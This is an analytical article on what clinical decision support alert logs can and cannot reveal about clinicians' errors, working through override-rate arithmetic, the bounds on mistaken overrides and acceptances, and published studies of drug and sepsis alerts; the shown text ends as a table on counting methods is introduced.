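# Override and acceptance logs from clinical decision support as data on human error

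## What alert logs record and what counts as human error

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians warnings, predictions or recommendations about a particular patient during care. Examples include pop-ups that appear when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact, scores that mark a patient as likely to have sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and, more recently, a language model's comments on a clinician's work. Hospital record systems log these messages and clinicians' responses. A clinician accepts an alert by following its advice or recording agreement with it, and overrides an alert by going ahead without following its advice. The override rate is the share of displayed alerts that clinicians override. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) cites published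 rates of up to 96%.

Alert logs are large and come from real work, but counts of overrides and acceptances don't directly measure human error. A doctor makes no mistake by overriding a bad alert and may make a serious one by following it. Whether a log can be used to distinguish errors from correct decisions depends on what each entry contains.

### One warning and the row it leaves

Take a doctor who orders the antibiotic clarithromycin for a patient already on simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. Clarithromycin slows the body's breakdown of simvastatin, and the build-up can damage muscle. The record system checks the new order against a list of known interactions, finds the pair and puts a warning on the screen. The doctor has to respond before the order can go any further, which makes this an interruptive alert. (A passive alert appears on the screen and needs no answer.) The doctor clicks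 the button to continue, picks a reason from a menu and goes on to the next task. The log gains a row something like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Alert shown | 10:42:07 |
| Response | 10:42:11 |
| User | Physician 5513 |
| Patient | 20871 |
| Alert type | Drug–drug interaction: clarithromycin, simvastatin |
| Button pressed | Override |
| Reason code | Will monitor as recommended |

The row is invented, but its fields are typical. In *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, Chen, Cutrona and colleagues (2023) drew a similar set from the event logs of Epic, a commercial record system: identifiers for the alert and for each time it fired, the times of firing and response, the trigger, the action taken, the override reason and any orders the clinician signed from the alert. HL7's *CDS Hooks*, a published standard for connecting decision-support services to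 record systems, specifies fewer fields. A service sends its advice as a "card", and the feedback on each card consists of the card's identifier, an outcome of "accepted" or "overridden", the time, any suggestions the user accepted and, optionally, a reason for overriding.

Neither format has a field for whether the advice was right. Suppose one patient stopped taking simvastatin last week and nobody has updated the medication list. Another takes a low dose and has had the same antibiotic before without trouble. A third is frail, has poor kidney function and is at real risk of harm. If the doctor presses the same button and picks the same reason for all three, their rows in the log will be identical except for the patient number and the time.

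The row also doesn't show whether the doctor read the warning. Four seconds passed between display and response. Baysari, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance*, call this interval dwell time and expect it to be shorter when users do not read an alert in full. That is reasonable on average, but dwell time is weak evidence about a single row. A doctor who has seen the same warning fifty times may recognise it in a second, and a long interval may only mean that a phone call interrupted the doctor. Baysari and colleagues also point out that anyone who judges alerts by their override rate assumes that users read them and found them irrelevant.

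The row also records nothing that happened after 10:42:11. It shows that the doctor promised to monitor the patient, but not whether the monitoring took place. The drug-interaction study *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, whose menu of reasons included the one in the example, checked such promises by chart review. A pharmacist went through the patient's record from the date of the alert onwards and looked for a test ordered within a set period. A prescriber may also change the order an hour later, perhaps after a pharmacist calls, and Baysari and colleagues list such late changes among the effects that an override rate misses.

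Record systems keep traces of later activity in other files. In *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, Amroze, Field and colleagues (2019) combined access logs and audit logs to follow what doctors did after opening a passive alert. Access logs show who opened which part of the record and when, and audit logs show what the user viewed, created or changed. The codes in these files were hard to interpret, so the team created simulated patients, triggered alerts for them and had a physician open the alerts and click through the charts while a data manager searched the logs for the mark each click had left. Even with the codes worked out, the method shows only that an action came soon after an alert, and the doctor might have taken that action anyway.

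### One word, several behaviours

An alert log can record an "override" even when staff report doing what the alert asked. In the Epic logs that Chen and colleagues used, an alert reminded clinic staff to ask patients about smoking. The action field read "acknowledge/override warning" both when staff reported that they had done the screening and when they put it off. The researchers had to use the override-reason field to tell these cases apart, since one of the options was that the staff member had already documented the screening. An analyst who counted every such entry as a rejection would have counted completed work as refusals. To check whether the documentation existed, Chen and colleagues had to consult a different part of the record.

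Other menus don't clearly separate refusing advice from preparing to follow it. The blood-pressure alert in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* offered override reasons such as "will review chart" and "will discuss with patient", which describe a plan without implying disagreement. It also had a separate button for a reminder at the next visit. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* uses a stricter test and counts a response only if the alert led to an action such as placing an order or documenting a diagnosis. Acknowledging, deferring or dismissing the alert doesn't count, so a doctor who dismissed it and then acted on it by another route might well not be counted as responding.

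Passive alerts may not require a button press, so researchers infer the physician's response from the orders. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* defines overrides differently by type of alert. An interaction warning counts as overridden if the physician ordered both drugs, and a dose warning if the physician left the dose-related parts of the order, such as the daily dosage, unchanged. Acceptance is harder to identify because it often consists of an order that never went through. In the data behind *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system*, a withdrawn order left only the record of the alert. If the physician then prescribed a different drug, the researchers counted it as an independent order because they could not tell whether the physician had meant it as a replacement. The physician might have withdrawn the original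 order because of the warning, a change of mind about the diagnosis, or a misclick.

Physicians may also withdraw an order after an alert and later re-enter it. Park and colleagues, who studied passive drug alerts in a Seoul emergency department, noticed that physicians often repeated a prescription after the original order was logged as not overridden. They therefore also counted an identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours as an override. This wider definition includes the repeat prescriptions, but it also includes cases where a physician withdrew the order, checked a laboratory result and then had good grounds to go ahead.

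Under the HL7 standard, the record system sends no feedback if the user never interacts with a card, partly because the user might still act on it later. The outcome "accepted" requires the user to accept at least one listed suggestion, so a card that contains information but no suggestions is never recorded as accepted, even if the clinician follows it.

The unit of counting also varies. If staff postponed the smoking alert, it came back after ten minutes or when someone reopened the chart, so a clinician who deferred it twice and then did the screening would leave three entries. The knowledge-base study instead merged successive alerts about the same drug, patient and doctor into a single order. Both choices are defensible, but they give different denominators for any rate.

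### Cancelling an order and confirming a prediction

The clarithromycin warning is a rule-based drug alert, the older and simpler kind of tool. The software compares an order with fixed rules about drug pairs, doses, allergies, age or kidney function, and the clinician then cancels, changes or continues the order. Responding to the alert is nearly the same as making the clinical decision, because pressing "continue" prescribes the drug.

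Predictive tools estimate how likely it is that a patient has a condition or will develop it, usually from many measurements. The clinician responds to a claim about the patient and decides on treatment separately. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes TREWS, a machine-learning system for sepsis. The clinician can confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information is available. Clinicians order treatment in another section of the same page, so a doctor can dismiss the alert and still give antibiotics, or confirm it when the antibiotics are already running. A pause is neither an acceptance nor an override, and an analyst has to decide how to handle it.

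For some predictive tools, the recorded response contains even less information. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes staff responses to the Epic Sepsis Model, another widely deployed predictor, in terms of alerts "acknowledged". Acknowledging a prediction registers only that it arrived, and the clinician may agree with it or think it absurd.

*Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (Hijjawi and Ssentongo, 2026) describes a sepsis alert at an academic hospital in Pennsylvania that isn't predictive in this sense, because it fires when a patient meets fixed criteria. It appears when a clinician opens the chart, and the clinician can continue to the chart, open a tool for ordering sepsis treatment, or document why treatment is unnecessary. The listed reasons include a suspected non-infectious cause and an intention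 to write comfort-care orders. A clinician who suspects a non-infectious cause thinks the alert is wrong about the diagnosis. One who plans comfort care may agree that the patient has sepsis and still have good reason not to treat it, so the same alert can be right about the diagnosis and wrong about what to do.

### Error as a fraction

Safety engineers express human error as a rate. The human error probability of a task is the number of errors people make on it divided by the number of opportunities to make them. If a nurse misreads 3 labels in 1,000, the probability is 0.003.

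Human reliability analysis estimates how often people make errors in a given task. It developed largely around nuclear power stations, where risk models had to include failure rates for operators as well as for pumps and valves. Analysts have often had to rely on expert judgement and simulator trials, because few workplaces count both errors and opportunities for error. Data from real work with automated advice would be especially useful, because more and more jobs consist of checking a machine's recommendations, and analysts could use an observed error rate as a starting value for similar tasks. Alert logs record every alert, each of which is an opportunity for error, and every response, but they do not show how many of the responses were errors.

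Human error here depends on whether the alert was right for the patient and whether the clinician accepted or overrode it, which gives four combinations.

| | Clinician accepts | Clinician overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Alert right for the patient | *a*: correct acceptance | *b*: mistaken override |
| Alert wrong for the patient | *c*: mistaken acceptance | *d*: correct override |
| Total in the log | *a* + *c* | *b* + *d* |

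A mistaken override is the rejection of an alert that was right for the patient: the frail patient gets the clarithromycin and keeps taking the simvastatin. A mistaken acceptance is the following of an alert that was wrong for the patient, as when a doctor withholds the best antibiotic because of a drug the patient no longer takes. With *N* for the total number of alerts, the main quantities are:

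- override rate: (*b* + *d*) / *N*
- alert precision, the share of alerts shown that were right for the patient: (*a* + *b*) / *N*
- probability of a mistaken override, given a right alert: *b* / (*a* + *b*)
- probability of a mistaken acceptance, given a wrong alert: *c* / (*c* + *d*)
- probability of either error, over all alerts: (*b* + *c*) / *N*

Clinicians can mistakenly override only correct alerts and mistakenly accept only wrong ones, so the denominator for each error should include only the alerts where that error was possible. A single "error rate" over all alerts mixes the two errors in proportions that depend on how accurate the alerts are, so it can change when a hospital retunes its software even if clinicians are as careful as before.

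A log supplies the two column totals, *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*. An analyst can use these to compute the override rate, but none of the other quantities on the list. Those require someone to fill in the rows by going back to the patients and judging, against stated criteria, which alerts were right. This later judgement is called an adjudication.

Measured precision depends heavily on the criteria. Park and colleagues required an alert to suit the patient's condition and also to have helped the physician with the prescription. An accurate warning about something the physician already knew would not meet that standard, so measured precision would be lower than under a rule that required only that the warning be true of the patient. They also allowed for cases that reviewers could not decide, because their passive system stored no reasons. Those cases do not fit in the four-cell table, and an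 analyst who drops them is assuming that they resemble the rest.

### The cases with no row

Alert logs cover only the alerts that fired. A tool can also fail to alert when it should, for instance because an interaction is missing from its list or because a patient's sepsis does not look like the cases a model was trained on. The log then does not show whether the clinician caught the problem unaided or missed it too, perhaps because the lack of a warning seemed reassuring. Reliability analysts would want to know about these misses in particular, since people who rely on automated advice may stop looking for what it leaves out.

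Under the HL7 standard, a service with no guidance to offer returns an empty list of cards. Every feedback entry must name a card, so there can be no feedback on these calls. The standard does give each call to a service its own identifier, so a hospital could list and count the calls that produced no card, but the list wouldn't show when the lack of a card was a mistake.

Finding the mistakes requires starting from the patients. Michaels, Stanaj and colleagues (2024) did this for a sepsis alert in maternity care in *Impact of revised criteria set on electronic early‐warning infection alerts*. Clinicians reviewed the charts of delivery visits with a recorded sepsis diagnosis and looked for cases in which sepsis had begun before any alert fired. Because the review included only diagnosed cases, it would miss any that neither the software nor the staff ever caught.

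An alert log records the number of acceptances and overrides, as the system defines them, only for cases in which the tool produced an alert. Can other evidence supply enough of the missing information to estimate a human error probability from the log?

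## What acceptance and override rates can prove by arithmetic alone

Acceptance and override rates can be used to calculate some limits on how often clinicians erred, without reviewing patients' charts. These limits can be narrow or too wide to be useful, depending mainly on how often the alerts were right.

Write *o* for the override rate, *p* for alert precision, *m* for the probability of a mistaken override given a right alert, and *f* for the probability of a mistaken acceptance given a wrong one. Right alerts make up a share *p* of all alerts, and clinicians override a share *m* of them, so mistaken overrides account for *pm* of all alerts. Wrong alerts make up the remaining 1 − *p*. Clinicians accept a share *f* of these and override the rest, which adds (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) in correct overrides. Every override is one or the other, so

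*o* = *pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)

The log gives the override rate, but that number alone can't determine what share of alerts were right, how often clinicians overrode the right ones, or how often they overrode the wrong ones. Suppose clinicians override 90% of alerts. Perhaps all the alerts are right, and clinicians wrongly override nine in ten. Perhaps only 10% are right, and clinicians accept exactly those and override the rest, making no mistakes. Or perhaps nobody reads the alerts, and staff click "override" nine times out of ten whatever is on the screen.

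Even when the analyst knows the precision, an override rate can't prove that clinicians read the alerts or tell right ones from wrong ones. Clinicians who ignore the content override right and wrong alerts at the same rate, so *m* and 1 − *f* both equal *o*, and the equation then holds for every value of *p*.

### What a known precision adds

Suppose reviewers have established *p*, by going through charts or by comparing alerts with later diagnoses. Two unknowns remain, but both are proportions and have to lie between 0 and 1. Rearranging the equation gives

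*m* = [*o* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)] / *p*

This is smallest when *f* is 0 and largest when *f* is 1, so

max(0, (*o* − (1 − *p*)) / *p*) ≤ *m* ≤ min(1, *o* / *p*)

If clinicians override more alerts than there are wrong ones, at least the excess must be overrides of right alerts, which sets the lower limit on mistaken overrides. The upper limit is the total number of overrides.

The same reasoning gives the total error. Clinicians correctly override *o* − *pm* of all alerts, so the wrong alerts they accept come to (1 − *p*) − (*o* − *pm*). Adding the mistaken overrides, *pm*, gives

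total error per alert = 2*pm* + 1 − *p* − *o*

Each mistaken override counts as two errors because the number of acceptances in the log is fixed. For every correct alert that a clinician overrides, one more of the logged acceptances must have been of an incorrect alert.

The table applies these formulas to 1,000 alerts, of which clinicians override 900 and accept 100.

| Precision | Case | Right alerts | Mistaken overrides | Mistaken acceptances | *m* | Total error |
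|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Fewest errors | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | Most errors | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 20% |
| 50% | Fewest errors | 500 | 400 | 0 | 80% | 40% |
| 50% | Most errors | 500 | 500 | 100 | 100% | 60% |

With a precision of 50%, the hospital can show without examining individual responses that many overrides were mistakes. Only 500 alerts were wrong, so at least 400 of the 900 overrides rejected correct alerts. Clinicians therefore missed at least four in five of the correct alerts.

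If 100 of 1,000 alerts are right (a precision of 10%) and clinicians accept 100, total error can't exceed 20%, because at most they reject all 100 right alerts and accept 100 wrong ones. But *m*, the share of right alerts they reject, could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. A hospital could truthfully report that its staff respond correctly to at least 80% of alerts while they miss every warning that mattered. There is also little reason to assume that *m* is low. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false positives can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians overlook true warnings too. If so, *m* may be high in logs with many false positives, where the counts constrain it least.

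More generally, the possible values of *m* span at most (1 − *p*)/*p*, and those of *f* span at most *p*/(1 − *p*). At a precision of 10%, with the same 90% override rate, *f* must lie between 0 and 11%, while *m* is unconstrained. At a precision of 90%, the range for *m* is at most 11 percentage points wide. An analyst measuring how often people miss good warnings should therefore look for alerts that are usually right, even if there are fewer of them.

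When 10% of alerts are right and clinicians override 90%, they accept as many alerts as are right. They can do this without judging any single alert, even though it looks like good calibration. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that about 90% of subjects matched their response rate to the expected share of true alarms. If clinicians accept a random tenth of the alerts, they miss 90% of the right ones and accept 10% of the wrong ones, for a total error of 18%, close to the worst possible at these rates. If they override everything, total error falls to 10%, although they miss every right alert. A ranking by total error would therefore place a hospital where staff ignore the system completely above one where they accept alerts at random.

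All of this treats *p* as a fact, but *p* depends on who decides which answers are correct. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 participants each assessed 27 images while seeing a model's prediction. Rescoring against an independent radiologist standard then changed the correct answer for five of the images. For three of these, 101 instances of agreement with the model were reclassified from over-reliance to appropriate reliance. For the other two, 51 instances were reclassified the opposite way. The participants' answers, and therefore the acceptance rate, stayed the same, but the model's precision and the participants' errors both changed.

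### Rates that change or differ

The equation gives little reason to think that a change in the override rate is easier to interpret than its level, though hospitals often track the rate over time hoping that it will be. Here are three possible explanations for a rise from 60% to 65% at an invented hospital.

| | *p* | *m* | *f* | *o* | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40% | 30% | 20% | 60% | 24% |
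| Staff miss more right alerts | 40% | 42.5% | 20% | 65% | 29% |
| Staff accept fewer wrong alerts | 40% | 30% | 11.7% | 65% | 19% |
| A smaller share of alerts is right | 30% | 30% | 20% | 65% | 23% |

The same five-point rise can accompany worse attention, better judgement, or no change in the clinicians. Precision can fall without a change to the software, since the same rule may fire on different patients.

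*Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) reports a rise of about this size in 2.7 million drug alerts shown to 993 doctors at a Seoul hospital. The override rate began to rise after 12 months, and averaged 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. The paper suggests that doctors had become familiar with the system and possibly tired of it. Familiarity could lower *f* and fatigue could raise *m*, with opposite consequences for patients, but the study didn't assess whether the overrides were appropriate. The rise was larger among doctors who received more alerts, which fits fatigue but also fits familiarity, because those doctors had more practice at recognising bad alerts.

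An investigation sometimes finds several causes at once. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) looked into why overrides of one alert jumped in April 2023 at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. The alert warns staff that a patient isn't under the right isolation precautions for an infection. The hospital's dashboard showed the jump but not its causes, and technical staff found no fault or change in the alert's logic. Focus groups pointed to the end of universal masking at around that time and, at the site with most of the overrides, to nurses who were new to the role and thought the alert was outside their job. The new masking policy could change how often the alert is right, and inexperience could change how often nurses miss a correct alert.

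A falling override rate is just as hard to interpret. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured how physicians used a language model's advice after first answering unaided. When the advice carried a supporting citation, physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34% without one. Physicians who had been right resisted incorrect advice 35% of the time, down from 92%. In these cases, the citation lowered *m*, the rate of rejecting correct advice, from 66% to 23%, but raised *f*, the rate of accepting incorrect advice, from 8% to 65%. At these rates, the greater acceptance reduces total error only if the advice, rather than the physician, is right in more than 57% of such disagreements.

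Comparisons between clinicians have the same problem, because clinicians see different patients. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (Massmann, Petry and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,361 alerts at Sanford Health, a US health system. The alerts warn that a patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain anti-inflammatory painkillers. Emergency clinicians overrode 4% of them and rheumatologists 57%. But across all departments, clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such a drug before and only 4% of those for first-time users. If two departments both matched these averages, a department where nine in ten alerts concerned repeat users would override about 54% of its alerts, and one where one in ten did would override about 10%, even though both had the same override rate for each kind of patient.

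At Sanford, primary care clinicians still had 2.7 times the odds of overriding after Massmann and colleagues adjusted for earlier prescriptions and other factors, so patient mix wasn't the whole explanation. Earlier use also doesn't obviously justify an override. A patient who has taken the drug without trouble may well be safe, but long-term use at high doses can cause serious harm such as stomach bleeding, and the drug accumulates in patients who break it down slowly.

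*Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* examined an emergency department where physicians overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill. Residents overrode 64% and faculty 56%. Both patterns persisted after statistical adjustment for the other factors in the data, which didn't include whether the alert was right. A high personal override rate also doesn't necessarily mean that each override is less defensible. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) compared prescribers who overrode 95.0% of kidney-related drug alerts with others who overrode 78.9%, and reviewers judged similar shares of the two groups' overrides appropriate (28.4% and 31.6%).

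### Pooling different alerts

Hospitals often also report a single override rate for all their alerts, even though rates can differ greatly between types of alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found override rates of 2.1% to 87.1% for alerts about drugs in older patients and 82% to 96.8% for dose alerts. The share of overrides that reviewers found appropriate varied just as widely.

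Suppose a hospital's system shows 900 duplicate-order alerts, of which 5% are right, and 100 allergy alerts, of which 90% are right. Clinicians override 95% of the duplicate-order alerts and 45% of the allergy alerts. Pooled, the override rate is 90% and the precision is 13.5%, which puts *m* between 26% and 100%. When the two types are analyzed separately, *m* is between 39% and 50% for the allergy alerts but could be anywhere from 0% to 100% for the duplicate-order alerts. Clinicians are therefore overriding at least 35 of the 90 correct allergy alerts, which can't be seen in the pooled figures.

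If the hospital then switches off the duplicate-order alerts, its override rate drops from 90% to 45%, even though staff respond to allergy alerts exactly as before. Someone reading the dashboard might think the staff were paying more attention.

### Blaming the clinician or the tool

People who interpret override rates have to supply the missing numbers themselves, usually without saying so. Some treat a high override rate as a sign of poor attention. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu, 2026) defines alert fatigue partly by elevated override rates, so frequent overriding automatically counts as evidence of fatigue. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* concludes that high override rates effectively cancel the safety benefits of alerts, because desensitised clinicians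 may miss the important ones.

In its crudest form, this reading assumes that every alert is right. Then *p* is 1, the equation shrinks to *o* = *m*, and the override rate is the human error probability. Few people would defend that assumption if they saw it written down. A more plausible version accepts that many alerts are wrong but still treats the override rate as a rough measure of how many right ones clinicians miss. The difference between the two is

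*o* − *m* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *f* − *m*)

The override rate equals *m* only if all the alerts are right or clinicians override right and wrong alerts equally often. Anyone who reads a 90% override rate as a 90% miss rate is assuming one of these. If some alerts are wrong and clinicians are even slightly better than chance at telling them from right ones, the override rate overstates *m*, sometimes by a lot. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* mentions a medical centre where a later review classed 92% of alerts as clinically insignificant. If insignificant alerts count as wrong, staff there could have overridden 92% of alerts without missing a significant one.

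Software teams tend to assume the opposite, that clinicians had good reason to override and the alert needs fixing. This sets *m* to 0, so precision can be no higher than the acceptance rate. A 90% override rate would then mean that at most 10% of alerts were right. If clinicians also never accept a wrong alert, precision equals the acceptance rate.

Al Wahsh and colleagues label the Mayo Clinic's most-overridden alerts "malfunctioning", and their expert panel agreed about some of them. Nurses overrode 98% of the alerts about suicidal thoughts, for example, which the panel said fired on an old diagnosis such as depression instead of the reason for admission. But for four of the eight alerts with stable and very high override rates, the panel's explanation was a regulatory requirement. An alert that exists for compliance may correctly report a missing assessment at a moment when the nurse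 can't do anything about it, so the override alone doesn't establish that the message was false.

Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) came close to testing whether non-acceptance reliably means a bad alert in *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*. They took 2.99 million alerts from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, of which users had accepted 12.3%, and trained models to predict which alerts users wouldn't accept. From the models they extracted rules of the form "do not fire this alert when...", and kept 1,727 that met several requirements, including that users had not accepted more than 98% of the alerts each rule covered. If non-acceptance reliably meant a bad alert, nearly all of these proposed rules should have been good.

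Liu and colleagues classed 96 of the proposals as helpful, about one in eighteen. Of these, 76 fully or partly matched changes the hospital had already made, and clinical staff endorsed the other 20. One sensible proposal was to stop warning about painkillers in pregnancy on the postpartum ward, where the patients had already given birth. Another would have silenced an urgent suicide-risk alert for staff logged in under a behavioural health consultation department. Reviewers rejected it because the login department had no bearing on whether the patient was at risk, and they suggested retraining the staff. They made a similar suggestion in response to a proposal to silence an alert about missing weights for children at one hospital. The postpartum and suicide-risk alerts had met the same threshold for non-acceptance, but reviewers blamed the rule for the first and the staff for the second.

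The study shows that an extremely low acceptance rate is weak evidence that an alert should be removed. It doesn't show that clinicians were wrong in the other 1,631 cases, because some of those proposals may have been harmless or merely useless.

### Overrides as expert preferences

On a more ambitious reading, an override is an expert's opinion about what would have been better. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for this reading. It compares overrides with the data behind reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a language model's outputs and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. A clinician who rejects a recommendation and does something else has also expressed a preference between two options. The clinician is an expert, the choice has real consequences, and the patient's later progress may show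 whether it was a good one. The argument applies best to chronic disease, where the same clinicians see the same patients for months, and less well to a single drug alert.

Singh and colleagues argue that some clinicians' responses deserve more trust than others. In their main example, software recommends that three clinicians start a patient with heart failure on an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that reduces hospital admissions. An experienced internist checks the patient's kidney function and potassium and accepts. A nurse practitioner two years out of training agrees with the evidence but has never started the drug on his own, so he overrides and refers the patient to a cardiologist. A third clinician, also early in her career, accepts because she accepts 95% of all recommendations. A simple count gives two acceptances and one override, but on Singh and colleagues' account, only the internist's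 response is reliable evidence of whether the recommendation is good.

They sort overrides into five types by cause. The examples below are theirs, and the last column relates each type to the equation.

| Type | Example | Probable meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient reports not taking a medicine, and the chart doesn't show it | Alert wrong for this patient, so a correct override |
| Judgement | An internist rejects the drug because potassium is 5.6 | Correct if the internist's judgement is sound |
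| Workflow | No time to counsel the patient until next week | Alert right but action late, which may or may not be an error |
| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist to sign off | Depends on whether "right" means right in principle or possible here |
| Capability | A nurse practitioner has never started the drug and refers | Alert right, so a mistaken override, though perhaps a prudent one |

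The log doesn't contain these labels, which would let an analyst assign many overrides directly to *pm* or to (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*). Singh and colleagues propose to infer the type of override from what the clinician did instead, the clinician's past overrides, any stated reason and what more capable colleagues do. They expect the result to be a set of probabilities, since many overrides won't fit one category.

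Their framework also has a third response, which is to modify the recommendation, for example by changing the dose. As with a paused sepsis alert, the analyst has to decide how to count this, and *m* and *f* depend on that choice. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) object to two-way coding more broadly in *Over-Relying on Reliance*. Clinicians may follow part of a recommendation, and a wrong diagnosis from the software may still prompt a test that helps the patient. A log would record that as a mistaken acceptance or a correct override, neither of which describes what happened.

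The best argument for the framework is a failure that Singh and colleagues call suppression bias. Suppose 35 of 50 primary care clinicians override the heart-failure recommendation because they aren't confident about starting the drug. A system that learns from the majority will conclude that referral is better and stop recommending the drug, although the advice was right and the clinicians needed support. To prevent this, the framework gives each clinician a capability score, κ, for each area of medicine. The probability that a clinician prefers action *a′* to recommendation *r* is then

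σ(β(κ) × [*R*(*a′*) − *R*(*r*)])

Here *R* is the value of an action for that patient and setting, σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and β(κ) rises with the clinician's capability, κ. A highly capable clinician's choice should therefore follow the true values closely. As capability falls, choices become closer to random and count for less in training. The system alternates between estimating *R* and κ, using each estimate to improve the other.

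In another example from Singh and colleagues, experienced internists override the recommendation 15% of the time, mid-career nurse practitioners 55% and early-career ones 80%, and the pooled rate is 55%. A system that used only the pooled rate would rate the recommendation as mediocre. Singh and colleagues instead rely on the internists' rate and infer that the recommendation is right in about 85% of cases. If that is so, and all three groups see similar patients, *m* must lie between 47% and 65% for the mid-career group and between 76% and 94% for the early-career group. These ranges are useful, and calculating them requires no chart review.

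They depend on the 85%, though, and calculating that figure requires assuming that the internists accept all good advice and reject all bad advice. This is the software team's assumption, applied only to experts. It is more believable for experts, but a 15% override rate doesn't show that it's true. If only half the recommendations were right, internists who accepted all the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones would also override 15%.

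Singh and colleagues recognise much of this. Experts may share a bias from their training or local custom, and giving them more weight would then amplify it. If the system stops making a recommendation, clinicians can no longer accept or override it, so the log will never contain evidence that dropping it was a mistake. The system also estimates values from clinicians and clinicians' capability from those values, so it could settle on any set of estimates that agree with each other. Their safeguard is to check the results against patient outcomes, using methods that separate the effect of a decision from the severity of the illness that prompted it. Outcomes provide the information about *p* that the override rate lacks. The framework grew out of work on a single platform, its override rates are illustrative, and Singh and colleagues had not yet validated its predictions when they published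 it in April 2026.

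## Counts of overrides in drug-alert logs

Most studies of drug-alert logs find that doctors override more than half of the alerts, but the rates vary widely. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, which reviews data from 2000 to 2017, reports average override rates of 46.2% to 96.2% across 23 studies. Within one of these studies, doctors overrode 94% of drug-interaction alerts in the emergency department and 57% on general wards. The ends of the range aren't exact, since the review's tables give another study's override rate as both 89.4% and 71.7%.

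### Rates at four health systems

Bryant, Fletcher and Payne (2014), in *Drug interaction alert override rates in the Meaningful Use era*, analyzed four days of alerts from June 2013 at a large teaching hospital system that had already worked hard to reduce its alerts. Over those days, 461 physicians entered 18,354 medication orders and saw 2,455 alerts. They overrode 95.1% of the drug-drug interaction alerts and 90.9% of the drug-allergy alerts.

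Bryant and colleagues also tested whether physicians who saw more alerts overrode a larger share of them, which could be a sign of alert fatigue (reduced attention blamed on too many or irrelevant alerts). The number of alerts per physician explained only about 3% of the variation in override rates (R² = 0.03, p = 0.41). The researchers concluded that alert fatigue did not seem to contribute to overrides.

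The test was weak, though. Each physician saw only about five alerts on average, so individual override rates were very noisy, and nearly all physicians overrode nearly all their alerts, which left little variation to explain. The number of alerts a physician saw in four days is also a poor guide to how many they had seen over the years. If the whole staff had stopped reading alerts long before June 2013, the result could have been the same.

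More recent data show even higher override rates for some alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, published in January 2026, counted 101,492 drug-allergy alerts at a hospital in Birmingham, Alabama, in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. The rate was about the same whether the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening (98.5%) or not (98.9%).

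Override rates are often high, but at Sanford Health clinicians overrode only 37% of the gene-based painkiller alerts that Massmann and colleagues studied between 2020 and 2024. The yearly rate stayed between 34% and 40%.

The largest of these counts comes from two hospitals in Riyadh. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) reports that doctors there overrode 95.2% of 4.4 million alerts from June 2015 to December 2017. The override rate varied considerably among seven of the eleven alert types.

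| Alert type | Alerts | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Dose range | 491,830 | 97.8% |
| Drug interaction | 318,809 | 97.3% |
| Duplicate drug | 3,549,736 | 94.7% |
| Drug allergy | 12,187 | 91.3% |
| Egg allergy | 226 | 64.2% |
| New drug allergy | 1,455 | 49.3% |
| Stop order | 1,116 | 1.9% |

The three most common types account for 98% of the alerts, so the overall rate almost entirely reflects those types. Duplicate-drug alerts alone make up four-fifths. Some of these probably came from routine prescribing. For example, a doctor who wanted to prescribe 9 mg of warfarin, a blood thinner, had to combine tablets of different strengths, which could set off several duplicate alerts.

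If the hospitals had switched off every duplicate-drug alert, doctors would have received 80% fewer alerts, but the override rate for the rest would have been 96.9%, slightly higher than before.

### How the definition changes the rate

Override rates are hard to compare between hospitals partly because researchers count overrides in different ways. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) reviewed 39 articles published between 2007 and 2017 and found two main methods. Some researchers count the buttons that prescribers click in the alert window. Others also check the patient's record for later changes that fit the advice, a method called event analysis. A doctor who dismisses a warning about warfarin and then lowers the dose has overridden the alert by the first method and accepted it by the second.

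Three of the articles used both methods. The last column below treats every alert that wasn't accepted as an override.

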